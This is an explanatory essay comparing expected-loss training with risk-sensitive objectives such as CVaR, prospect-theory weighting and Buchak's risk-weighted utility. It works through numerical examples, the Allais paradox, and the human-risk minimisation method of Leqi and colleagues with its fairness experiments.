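# Training machine-learning models on human-aligned risk measures instead of expected loss

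## What a risk measure is and how people weigh risk

A machine-learning model is a program with adjustable numbers, and training searches for settings that keep its mistakes small. The mistakes vary in size, so training minimises a single figure that summarises them, usually the average. People who face a gamble do not go by the average alone. Many buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average, and many of the same people buy lottery tickets. In *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization*, Leqi, Prasad and Ravikumar (2019) asked whether training could minimise a measure closer to the one people seem to use. Related proposals, some older, measure only the worst outcomes or let whoever builds or uses the model choose the attitude to risk.

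### From many losses to one number

A loss is a number that scores one prediction on one example, and a worse miss gets a larger number. For a spam filter the loss might be 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. For a model that forecasts house prices it might be the squared gap between forecast and sale price. Run the model over many examples and the losses form a loss distribution: so many small ones, so many large ones. The expected loss is the average of the model's loss over the distribution from which the data come. (Older texts call this average "the risk", which is confusing once other measures of risk enter the picture.)

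Nobody has the whole data distribution, so the standard procedure works with the training sample instead. Write ℓ(h; z) for the loss of model h on example z. Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, picks the model h for which

(1/n) × [ℓ(h; z₁) + ℓ(h; z₂) + … + ℓ(h; zₙ)]

is smallest over the n training examples. The hope that this model will also do well later rests on an assumption, namely that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution that the model will meet in use.

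Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, describe this recipe and then question its last step, taking the mean. The mean is only one property of a loss distribution, and they see no reason in principle to rely on it alone, only convenience and precedent. For instance, when one class is very rare, a classifier can have the lowest possible error rate and still do badly on that class.

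Leqi and colleagues give an example with two models. Model M1 has a loss of 0 with probability 0.95 and a loss of 100 with probability 0.05, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5. Model M2 has a loss of 5.01 every time. M1's expected loss is therefore lower by 0.01.

A risk measure is a rule that turns a whole loss distribution into one number, and expectation is one such rule. *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) treats this as the basic step in any optimisation under uncertainty, because a computer can only minimise a number, not a spread of outcomes. M2's loss is always 5.01, so every rule below returns 5.01 for it. The number a rule returns for M1 can then be read as the sure loss that is exactly as bad as M1's gamble under that rule.

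One obvious candidate is the worst possible loss, which for M1 is 100. This measure ignores how unlikely that loss is, and it is useless in some ordinary problems. Holland and Tanabe give the example of estimating the mean of a normally distributed quantity with squared error, where the worst case is infinite whatever the estimate. Another candidate adds some multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. M1's standard deviation is about 21.8, so its mean plus one standard deviation is 26.8, and M2 is clearly better. With five standard deviations, M1 scores about 114, which is worse than a model that loses 100 every time, even though M1 never loses more than that model and usually loses nothing.

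Defects like this one led finance researchers to write down axioms. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) call a rule a "risk measure" only if it satisfies four axioms. One of these, sub-additivity, requires that the measured risk of two portfolios held together never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Machine-learning authors use the term more loosely, for rules that need not satisfy the axioms. The looser sense is more useful here because human judgement may not satisfy them either.

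The choice of risk measure matters only when some mistakes produce larger losses than others. If every mistake has a loss of 1 and every correct answer has a loss of 0, the error rate determines the loss distribution, so no risk measure that penalises larger losses can rank a model with more errors above one with fewer.

### The average of the worst cases

Banks long relied on value-at-risk, the lowest threshold that the loss stays at or below with at least a stated probability. For M1 at 90% the threshold is 0, since the loss is 0 on 95% of occasions. At 96% it is 100. Acerbi and Tasche object that the threshold does not depend on the size of the losses above it. If M1 lost a million on the other 5% of occasions, its value-at-risk at 90% would still be 0.

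Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, fixes this by averaging the loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For α = 10%, half of M1's worst tenth consists of losses of 100 and the other half of zeros, so its CVaR is 50, against 5.01 for M2. At α = 5% or below, M1's CVaR is 100. At α = 100%, the tail includes every outcome, so CVaR equals the expected loss. Between 5% and 100%, M1's CVaR is 5/α, which exceeds 5.01 for every α below about 99.8%. The two models' expected losses are so close that almost any extra weight on the tail favours M2. The example shows that the rules can differ, but it is little evidence of which differences would matter in practice.

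*Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) explains that when the probability of a single loss value falls partly inside the tail, only the part needed to fill the tail counts. In M1, a loss of zero has a probability of 95%, and 5 percentage points of that belong in the worst tenth. The measure's name can lead people to average every loss at or above the 90% threshold instead. M1's threshold is 0, so that method includes every loss and gives 5. Averaging only the losses strictly above the threshold is also wrong, and gives 100.

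Names and symbols for conditional value at risk (CVaR) vary between papers. Acerbi and Tasche prefer "expected shortfall", and Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) also list "mean excess loss", "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR". Sarykalin and colleagues use α for the confidence level, so their α = 0.90 corresponds to a tail fraction of 10%.

### How people weigh a gamble

Economists' standard account of choice under risk is expected utility, the sum of the outcomes' scores, each weighted by its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers two problems and got answers that this account cannot explain. The payoffs depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, the managers chose between a sure $25,000 and an option that paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000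 if it was above 35. The sure money was the choice of 68%. The second problem was the same except that both options paid nothing if the change was below 30 points, and 77% took the riskier option.

Expected utility rules out that switch, because the change removes the same $25,000 from both options in the same circumstances and so should not affect which is better. Yet 53% of the managers switched this way. People seem to mind losing certainty more than they mind an equal drop in probability when the outcome was already uncertain.

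Tversky and Kahneman's own model, cumulative prospect theory (CPT), has three parts. The first is a reference point, often the status quo, against which people code outcomes as gains or losses. The second is a value function, which scores those gains and losses. Its curve flattens with distance from the reference point, so that the step from losing 10 to losing 20 hurts more than the step from 110 to 120, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. This steepness is loss aversion. In the experiments, the median subject wanted about $202 on the winning side of a coin toss before accepting a $100 loss on the other. Fitted to each subject separately, the value function had these median parameters:

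- for a gain x, v(x) = x^0.88
- for a loss of size x, v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88

The third part is a weighting function, which replaces probabilities with decision weights. Its shape is an inverse S, steep near 0 and near 1 and shallow in the middle. For losses the 1992 curve is

w(p) = p^0.69 / [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69).

A probability of 0.05 gets a weight of about 0.11, 0.5 gets 0.45, and 0.95 gets only 0.85. If we apply the weight to M1 and leave the value function aside, M1 counts as a sure loss of about 11, more than twice its average, so M2 is the better choice.

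The 1992 experiment included almost exactly M1's gamble, in dollars, with a 5% chance of losing $100 and otherwise nothing. The median subject judged it as bad as a sure loss of $8. That is worse than the average loss of 5 but milder than the 11 given by the weighting function alone, and the value function accounts for the difference. Loss aversion has no effect here, because the factor 2.25 multiplies the losses on both sides of the comparison. But the value function also flattens as losses grow, so a loss of 100 feels less than twenty times as bad as a loss of 5. With its exponent of 0.88 included, the model gives a sure loss of about 8.3. An objective that takes only the weighting function from CPT, as the human risk of Leqi and colleagues does, can therefore be more cautious about M1 than the people whose weights it uses.

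The reference point can also matter. Suppose someone already lives with M2 and regards a loss of 5.01 as normal. M1 now offers a 95% chance of a small gain and a 5% chance of losing a further 94.99. Loss aversion no longer cancels out of the comparison, because M1 now involves both a gain and a loss. With the 1992 median parameters, switching to M1 is as bad as a sure extra loss of about 5.8. From a reference point of zero, the gap between the same two models was a little over 3. A training loss has no built-in reference point, so anyone who wants to use all of CPT in an objective has to choose one.

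These medians come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose repeatedly between a gamble and a list of sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. Each received a flat $25 regardless of their choices, though Tversky and Kahneman thought from other experiments that this made little difference. They also claimed a good fit only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and the probability of M1's bad outcome is right at the edge of that range. Below it, they warned, people may greatly overweight a tiny probability or neglect it, so the curve may be unreliable for very rare failures.

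People tend to avoid risk when a large loss is unlikely and to seek it when a large loss is likely, with the reverse pattern for gains. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. If M1's probabilities were swapped, so that it lost 100 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, a sure loss of 90 would be better both on average (90 against 95) and by CVaR over the worst tenth (90 against 100). But the median student judged this gamble equivalent to a sure loss of $84, and so would have chosen it over losing 90.

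### Weights that depend on rank

The word "cumulative" in CPT refers to how the weights attach to outcomes. For losses, start from the worst outcome and work inwards. The weight of an outcome is

w(probability of a loss at least this bad) − w(probability of a strictly worse loss).

Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a die roll that wins you the number rolled, in dollars, if it is even and loses you that amount if it is odd. The possible losses are 5, 3 and 1, each with probability 1/6. On the 1992 curve, the loss of 5 gets a weight of w(1/6), about 0.23, the loss of 3 gets w(1/3) − w(1/6), about 0.12, and the loss of 1 gets about 0.10. The weights differ despite the equal probabilities because they depend on each outcome's rank. M1's 5% gets a weight of 0.11 because it is at the very bottom of the ranking. A 5% slice in the middle of a loss distribution, between the 45th and 50th percentiles,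 would get about 0.03.

The original prospect theory of 1979 transformed each probability separately. It could favour a dominated option, meaning one that was no better than another in any respect and worse in some, and it did not extend easily to gambles with many outcomes. The second fault makes it unsuitable for training. In a sample of n examples with n different losses, each loss has probability 1/n, so transforming the probabilities separately gives every loss the same weight. Once the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the result is the ordinary average. The weights must depend on the rank of each loss to pick out the extreme ones.

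### What training should minimise

The largest sure loss a developer should accept to avoid M1's gamble depends on the training objective. Training on the average sets it at 5. Rockafellar thinks expectations suit long-run operation, where ups and downs can safely average out, but not cases where the serious risks are close at hand. Copying human weighting raises the acceptable loss to 8 or 11, depending on how much of CPT is included, and also copies people's readiness to gamble when a large loss is already likely. Penalizing bad tails with CVaR can set it anywhere from 5 to 100, depending on α, and the definition of CVaR includes no rule for choosing α.

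The remaining option is to have the designer or the user decide how much weight to give risk. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) takes a similar approach with language models. Its method is meant to make a model's choices fit the risk preferences of a given persona, so a cautious persona and a bold one should lead to different choices about the same gamble.

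## The case for minimising expected loss

Two arguments support the average as a training objective. The first is that good and bad luck cancel out over many decisions, so whoever has the lowest expected loss almost certainly ends up with the lowest total loss. The second derives an average from four conditions on consistent choice, but it averages how bad each loss is for the agent, which need not be proportional to the loss itself.

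### Many small decisions

Suppose M1, the model that loses 100 5% of the time and nothing otherwise, makes 1,000 independent predictions. Its expected total loss is 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 690. The median student in the 1992 experiment thought one such gamble was as bad as a sure loss of 8. A developer with that attitude would choose a model that always loses just under 8 over M1, and would lose nearly 8,000 over the 1,000 predictions. The chance that M1 would lose 8,000 or more is below one in ten thousand.

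This works because the expected total grows in proportion to the number of predictions, n, while the standard deviation of the total grows only with √n. How large n has to be depends on the gap between the models. M1's expected advantage over M2's steady 5.01 is 0.01 per prediction, so it takes about 4.75 million predictions for M1's total advantage to equal one standard deviation of the total. A busy spam filter makes that many predictions, but a model that advises on organ transplants probably never will.

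In *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma applies the argument to machines. Thoma argues that an artificial agent acting on behalf of its designers should be risk neutral in each choice, choosing by expectation alone, because the aggregate outcome is then almost certainly better. The average loss is also convenient to optimise, since a random batch of examples gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient.

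### From four axioms to an average

None of this helps with a single decision. The theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 does apply there. It concerns an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
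- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B if and only if "A with probability p, otherwise C" is at least as good as "B with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p above zero.

The argument for minimising expected loss relies mostly on the independence axiom. Suppose a coin is tossed before the choice between M1 and M2 takes effect. On heads you lose 100 whichever model you chose, and on tails you get the model you chose. If you prefer M2 without the coin, you should still prefer it with the coin, because your choice makes no difference on heads. CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes violates this axiom. Without the coin, M2 has the lower CVaR, 5.01 against 50 for M1. With the coin, the worst tenth consists entirely of losses of 100 under either model, so both have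 a CVaR of 100 and M2 is no longer preferred.

The route from the axioms to an average is short. Take losses between 0 and 100. By continuity, each loss x has a probability q(x) such that losing x for certain is exactly as bad as losing 100 with probability q(x) and nothing otherwise. Independence lets us replace every loss in a gamble with its equivalent. A gamble with losses x₁, …, xₖ and probabilities p₁, …, pₖ then becomes a gamble that loses 100 with probability

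p₁q(x₁) + p₂q(x₂) + … + pₖq(xₖ)

and nothing otherwise. The agent wants this probability to be as small as possible. But the formula is simply the expectation of q, so the agent minimises expected disutility, with q as the disutility function. (Maximising expected utility is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

The agent's preferences determine the shape of q, which the axioms leave open. Savage (1972) explains in *Foundations of Statistics* that when outcomes are certain, any increasing function of a utility represents the same preferences. But for gambles, two functions whose expectations both represent the agent's preferences can differ only in their zero point and unit. They therefore have the same curvature, which is how the theory represents a person's attitude to risk.

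For training, this means that a developer who thinks one loss of 100 is worse than twenty losses of 5 should change the loss function and still minimise the average. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, which proposes a rival objective, argues that ERM can perform poorly when average performance is not the real goal. A defender of the axioms would answer that the developer should rescore the losses in such cases and keep averaging them.

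### Expected value and expected utility

The choice between M1 and M2 depends on how losses are scored. M1 has a 5% chance of losing 100, so the agent prefers M1 only if q(5.01) is above 0.05. If disutility is proportional to loss, q(5.01) is 0.0501 and the agent narrowly prefers M1. If disutility is the square of the loss, M1 scores 0.05 × 100² = 500 and M2 scores 5.01², or about 25. The agent then strongly prefers M2, and M1 is as bad as a sure loss of about 22. This agent is far more cautious than the students were, without distorting any probabilities.

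Leqi and colleagues write that someone following expected utility theory would choose M1. That is true only if disutility is proportional to loss, which makes expected utility the same as expected value. A preference for M2 is evidence against minimising expected raw loss, but an expected-utility maximiser can also prefer M2.

Other machine-learning papers also conflate the two. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts people who take a safe payoff of 80 with people who try for 200, and treats such settings as a failure of expected utility theory. Yet expected utility theory can explain both choices, the first with a utility function that flattens and the second with one that steepens. *KTO* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning language models, uses prospect theory to explain why people do not maximise expected value. It gives the example of a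 person who accepts $60 instead of a gamble with an expected value of $80. (The printed gamble pays $100 with probability 80% and $60 otherwise, which averages $92 and never pays less than $60. The example works if the second payoff is zero.) With that correction, someone whose utility is money to the power 0.4 would also take the $60, because its utility is 5.14 and the gamble's expected utility is 5.05. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) does separate the two ideas, noting that a utility function can already capture the fact that a first million euros feels like a larger gain than a second.

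The distinction goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. Consider a game that pays 2 if a coin lands tails on the first toss, 4 if it first does so on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds 1 to the expected payoff, so the expectation is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bernoulli explained this by diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit of money is worth less than the one before. If utility is the logarithm of the payoff, for example, the game is worth exactly as much as a certain payment of 4. Savage points out that the modern theory does not require marginal utility to diminish, and that it may increase over some ranges of wealth.

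### Choices that no utility function fits

To refute expected utility, a critic needs choices that conflict with every possible curve. The economist Maurice Allais had such a pair ready in May 1952, when he and Savage attended a symposium in Paris. Savage was there to present his own axioms for expected utility. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount that Allais put two hypothetical choices to him during a lunch break. The original payoffs were 100 million and 500 million francs, according to a journal article quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022). Savage's dollar version goes like this:

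- Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 pays $2,500,000 with probability 10%, $500,000 with probability 89%, and nothing with probability 1%.
- Gamble 3 pays $500,000 with probability 11% and otherwise nothing. Gamble 4 pays $2,500,000 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose Gamble 1 from the first pair and Gamble 4 from the second, and so did Savage. To see the conflict, set the utility of nothing at 0, and write h for the utility of $500,000 and m for the utility of $2,500,000. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

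h > 0.10m + 0.89h, and so 0.11h > 0.10m.

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means 0.10m > 0.11h. No values of h and m satisfy both inequalities. The money managers who switched in Tversky and Kahneman's Dow Jones problems broke the same rule.

Savage's answer was to imagine a lottery with 100 tickets that produces all four gambles.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
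| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, the choice within each pair makes no difference. On the other eleven tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between $500,000 outright and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage preferred the $500,000, so he changed his second answer to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original choice. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because $2,228.41 seems hardly more. But the man realises that if he already owned the car, he would not pay $93.85 for the radio.

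### Error or reasonable attitude?

Savage's change of mind shows that a thoughtful person can come to accept independence after first violating it. Dietrich and colleagues find his reasoning coherent but note that he never explains why the ticket-by-ticket comparison is right and the original one wrong. That he persuaded himself also doesn't mean that others would be persuaded. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes further and argues that Savage's case for expected utility as a norm relies heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted.

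Still, Kahneman and Tversky, who invented prospect theory, agreed with Savage about how people ought to choose. Their 1979 paper, as quoted by Dietrich and colleagues, describes the consequences of departing from expected utility as "normatively unacceptable" and suggests that people normally correct such preferences once they notice the inconsistency. This is awkward for anyone who wants to train a model on human weighting, because Kahneman and Tversky measured the weights to describe how people choose and, at least in 1979, did not recommend them. An essay on Read the Sequences adds that someone with Allais-style preferences can end up paying a penny to swap gambles and another penny to swap back.

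The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks the usual pattern can be rational. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she describes two people who both prefer $50 to a coin toss between $100 and nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory represents both preferences with the same kind of curve, although only Alice's reason is about what money is worth to her. Bob cares about the minimum, which is a property of the whole gamble, and comparing the Allais gambles ticket by ticket leaves out such properties.

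Buchak also cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin that is a problem for explaining all risk aversion by the curvature of the utility function. Suppose someone refuses a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich or poor they are. If the reason is that their utility function flattens as wealth grows, the utility of an extra dollar must fall by at least an eleventh with every $210 of extra wealth. This decline compounds, so even an unlimited gain adds only a limited amount of utility. Rabin showed that this person must then also refuse a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large, which hardly anyone would do.

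Her alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with a worse outcome x₁ and a better outcome x₂, which has probability p, expected utility is

u(x₁) + p × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

In a gamble with two outcomes, the agent is sure of at least the worse one and has a chance p of getting the better one. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where the function r describes how much the agent cares about a chance of doing better. With more than two outcomes, each step up to a better outcome is weighted by r(probability of doing at least that well). If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², chances of improvement count for less and the agent is cautious. M-Phi's *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) gives the square root as an example of a risk-seeking r.

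If the three Allais payoffs have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, expected utility favours Gamble 2 over Gamble 1, by 1.09 to 1, and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, by 0.20 to 0.11. With r(p) = p², Gamble 1 still scores 1, but Gamble 2 scores 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. Gamble 3 scores 0.0121 and Gamble 4 scores 0.02. The agent therefore chooses Gambles 1 and 4, as most people do. With the same r and utility proportional to money, M1 is as bad as a sure loss of 9.75. *What is risk aversion* groups Buchak's theory with cumulative prospect theory, since both add a risk function to the usual utilities and probabilities. Unlike cumulative prospect theory, Buchak's theory is meant as an account of what rationality permits.

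One weakness concerns what counts as an outcome. Savage remarked that a cash prize is much like a lottery ticket, because nobody knows what a gift of a thousand dollars will lead to. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg, 2017) raises a related objection to Buchak's theory, which is supposed to apply to a person's prospects as a whole. When the Allais gambles are written at that scale in one natural way, her model is risk-seeking. Buchak defends the theory against this objection in *Replies to Commentators* (2017), so the question is not settled.

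One can also reconcile the Allais choices with expected utility by redescribing the choice, an option listed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*. One could say that getting nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 is worse than merely getting nothing, so Gambles 2 and 4 have different worst outcomes. Savage accepted such redescriptions in moderation. For example, a pilot who risks his life in a stunt may be showing his colleagues his courage, which is a real benefit to him. But Savage also warned that if every odd choice is explained by a special outcome, the theory becomes true by definition.

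The dispute matters to a developer only if the model should reproduce the Allais pattern. An objective that is still an average cannot reproduce it, however the final payoffs are rescored. If the model does not need to reproduce the pattern, human violations of independence are no reason to stop averaging, and the developer's task is to choose the right loss function.

### Losses that do not average out

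The argument from many decisions needs losses that are numerous and close to independent. Suppose instead that one hidden fault causes all of M1's failures, so that its 1,000 predictions either all go well or all go wrong. The expected total is still 5,000, but now there is a 5% chance of losing 100,000. Much weaker links are enough to cause trouble. If any two losses have correlation ρ, and σ is the standard deviation of one loss, the variance of the average loss over n predictions is

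σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

As n grows, this variance approaches σ²ρ rather than zero. For M1, whose σ is about 21.8, a correlation of just 0.01 keeps the average's standard deviation at about 2.2 or more, however many predictions the model makes.

Copies of a system can also affect one another. In an LSE post, *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma uses the example of self-driving cars. A designer considering the whole fleet can look for the set of driving styles that is safest for everyone, while a designer considering only one car has to treat the behaviour of all the others as fixed.

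Expected utility can account for correlated losses, but only if the agent scores the total loss. Suppose M1 and a steady model that loses 8 every time each make 1,000 predictions, and disutility is the square of the total loss. If M1's failures are independent, its expected disutility is about 25 million, compared with 64 million for the steady model, so M1 is better. If the failures all happen together, M1's expected disutility is 500 million, and it is much worse. Squaring each loss separately gives an average of 500 per prediction for M1 and 64 for the steady model in both cases, so the steady model ranks higher even when M1's failures are independent and M1 is better overall. ERM averages a separate score for each example, so it cannot use a score that depends on the total.

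Savage made a similar distinction with food. Someone who would rather eat army rations at every meal than caviar at every meal would turn down a single draw with a one-in-ten chance of caviar for a whole year. The same person might accept a fresh draw at each meal. Savage argued that these are different lotteries because one leads to a steady diet and the other to a mixed one.

Who bears the losses also matters. A company may make a million predictions while each of its customers depends on only one. If one customer loses 100 and 19 others lose nothing, the others' better outcomes do not compensate the one who lost. This is why Thoma allows that an agent acting for an individual user might need to be risk averse.

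Some losses also prevent later decisions. If a loss of 100 shuts the service down, M1 has only about an 8% chance of completing 50 predictions. M2 completes all 50, although its expected loss per prediction is slightly higher.

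## The case for training on human probability weighting

When losses do not average out, a developer needs a rule other than the average, and one option is the rule people use. *Deep CPT-RL* (2021), a paper on agents that learn by trial and error, argues for this option. People handle risk imperfectly, but they take account of rare events with serious consequences, and doing so could prevent disasters in unfamiliar settings. They also judge outcomes in context, treating gains and losses differently.

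Leqi and colleagues brought the idea to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Developers often have goals beyond good average performance, such as fairness, and usually add a separate constraint for each one. Leqi and colleagues reasoned that because these goals come from people, a single objective that reflects human attitudes to risk might serve several of them at once. They took only the weighting of rare events from CPT, leaving out the reference point and the value function, which supply the context.

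### Weighting losses by rank

Their measure, human risk, is the average loss after a reweighting:

human risk = E[ℓ × w′(F(ℓ))].

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, F(ℓ) is the fraction of examples whose loss is no larger, and w′ is the slope of a CPT weighting function w. Examples where w is steep count for more than examples where it is shallow. The weights average 1 because w rises from 0 to 1. If w is a straight line, every weight is 1 and human risk equals expected loss.

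Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve is awkward here because its slope grows without limit near 0 and 1, so human risk could be infinite for some loss distributions. Leqi and colleagues therefore use a cubic curve that Marc Oliver Rieger and Mei Wang proposed in 2006:

w(p) = p + [3(1 − b)/(a² − a + 1)] × [p³ − (a + 1)p² + ap].

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the point where the curve crosses the diagonal, so that w(a) = a. The number b, also between 0 and 1, controls the curvature, and the curve is straight when b = 1. Whatever a is, b is the smallest weight that any example can get.

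All three experiments use a = 0.5, and the two on real data use b = 0.3. With those values the slope is

w′(p) = 2.4 − 8.4 × p(1 − p),

which gives these weights:

| Percentile of the loss | 0 (easiest) | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 100 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.4 | 1.64 | 0.83 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 1.64 | 2.4 |

The cubic gives the worst 5% of examples 11% of the total weight, the same share as the 1992 curve does, so M1 is again about 11. But it gives very rare failures less weight than the curve it stands in for. In a sample of 1,000, the 1992 curve multiplies the weight of the single worst example by 8.4, and the cubic multiplies it by only 2.4. However, Tversky and Kahneman did not trust their own curve at such small probabilities.

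The formula for human risk assumes that no two examples have exactly the same loss, which matters when reproducing these numbers. M2 has a loss of 5.01 on every example, so F is 1 for all of its losses, and the formula taken literally gives 2.4 × 5.01, or about 12. M1 also comes out at 12.0, slightly below M2, so the ranking flips. Giving a tied group the rise in w across all the ranks it occupies fixes this.

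The table is symmetric, so the easiest examples gain as much weight as the hardest. The middle half of the examples gets only 24% of the total weight. As long as the ranking stays the same, a 0.1 drop in loss on the easiest examples offsets a rise of up to 0.8 on the same number of median ones. It is hard to see why a developer would want that, except to match human psychology.

Human risk also reflects people's willingness to gamble when a large loss is likely. If M1's probabilities are swapped, its human risk is 89, so it is preferable to a sure loss of 90.

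### The update rule

Leqi and colleagues call the minimisation of human risk on the training sample empirical human risk minimisation, or EHRM. Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient for each example, meaning the direction in which a small change to the model would raise that example's loss fastest, and moves the model the opposite way. EHRM adds a ranking step:

1. Compute the loss on every training example and sort the losses.
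2. Turn each rank into a weight with w′.
3. Multiply each example's gradient by its weight, add up the results, and take a step against the sum.
4. Rank the losses again and repeat.

The rule treats the weights as fixed during a step, which is correct until two losses swap places in the ranking. Leqi and colleagues call the rule a heuristic. They report that it reduced human risk in practice, and they leave finding a provably good algorithm as an open problem. For neural networks, they rank the losses within each small batch instead of across the whole sample, so the "worst" example is only the worst in its batch.

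In classification, the extra weight on easy examples does less harm than one would expect from the table. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, the gradient with respect to the model's score shrinks as the model gives the right label a higher probability. The gradient is about 95 times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.05, so it stays small even when multiplied by 2.4. The weighting probably affects the model more by removing most of the influence of typical examples.

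### Skewness and surprise

The weights let human risk distinguish models whose losses have the same mean and variance. Leqi and colleagues prove this for a family of two-valued loss distributions, all with mean 1 and variance 1. Two members of the family, rescaled to avoid negative losses, are a model that loses 18 on a tenth of examples and 8 on the rest, and one that loses 0 on a tenth and 10 on the rest. Both average 9 with a standard deviation of 3, so ERM ranks them equally, as does any rule that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the first model's human risk is about 10 and the second's is about 8. As b rises towards 1, both risks approach 9.

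The two differ in skewness, which is positive when the long tail is on the side of large losses and negative when it is on the side of small ones. The preference resembles buying both insurance and lottery tickets, since it accepts a larger usual loss to avoid the rare 18 and to get a small chance of a 0. The second model is also better by CVaR over the worst tenth of cases (10 versus 18 for the first). But the first is better by CVaR over the worst 80% (9.25 versus 10 for the second), because that measure excludes the tenth of cases in which the second model loses nothing.

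A link with information theory gives the U-shaped weights a motive besides psychology. The information content of an event with probability P is −ln P, so rare events carry more of it. For an example whose loss is at rank p, Leqi and colleagues average the information content of two events, a loss no larger than this one and a loss larger than this one. The resulting weight is

−½ × ln[p(1 − p)].

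The weight this argument gives an example is ln 2, or about 0.69, at the median, 2.3 at the 99th percentile, and unbounded at the ends. A cubic with a = 0.5 and b = ln 2 roughly matches it around the middle. But the experiments on real data use b = 0.3, which gives a median example less than half the weight this argument would. The argument also gives equally surprising good and bad results the same weight, which a developer worried about failures has no reason to do.

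### Three experiments

Leqi and colleagues expected EHRM to avoid drastic losses in every subgroup, even if the average loss rose somewhat. They first tested it on artificial data with five normally distributed features. For 95% of examples, the target is the sum of the features plus a little noise. In the remaining 5%, where the first feature exceeds 1.645, that feature counts twice. A linear model has to use the same coefficient for the first feature in both groups, although the right value is 1 for the majority and 2 for the minority. They trained on 2,000 examples and tested on 20,000.

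EHRM had a lower minority loss than ERM at the values of b below 1, and the gap closed as b approached 1. The rough size of the effect can be calculated from the set-up. With unlimited data and half the squared error as the loss, ERM gives a coefficient of about 1.22. Excluding noise, the average loss is then 1.34 for the minority and 0.02 for the majority. Minimising human risk with b = 0.3 raises the coefficient to about 1.35, which cuts the minority's loss to about 0.92 and raises the majority's to about 0.05. CVaR with a small α had a lower minority loss than EHRM and a higher majority loss, but its minority loss rose steeply as α approached 1.

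Any objective that gives more weight to large losses should help this minority, because the experiment is designed so that its members have the largest losses. The experiment confirms that the weights work as intended, but it doesn't show whether real minorities also have the largest losses.

The second experiment used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, to predict who will reoffend. Leqi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 90% of the data and tested it on the rest. They split the test set into two groups by each of seven yes-or-no attributes and recorded the error rate of the group with less accurate predictions. Under EHRM, these error rates varied less across the attributes, but the error rate was higher than under ERM. They interpreted this as giving up some average performance to make performance more similar. However, a group doesn't benefit from similarity if its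 own error rate rises, and a developer could make error rates more similar just by making the best predictions worse.

In the third experiment, they trained a neural network to predict gender from the photographs in UTKFace, a collection of face images, and compared the results for white people with those for everyone else. They ran each method with 10 random seeds. An additional baseline, reweighing, weights the training examples so that race and label become statistically independent. EHRM uses only the losses, so unlike reweighing, it can be used when records of race are missing from the training data or illegal to use.

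| Mean over 10 seeds | EHRM | ERM with reweighing | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8751 | 0.8767 | 0.8767 |
| Equal-opportunity difference | −0.0440 | −0.0518 | −0.0502 |
| Statistical parity difference | −0.0825 | −0.0875 | −0.0881 |
| Average odds difference | −0.0116 | −0.0165 | −0.0173 |
| Theil index | 0.0859 | 0.0824 | 0.0855 |

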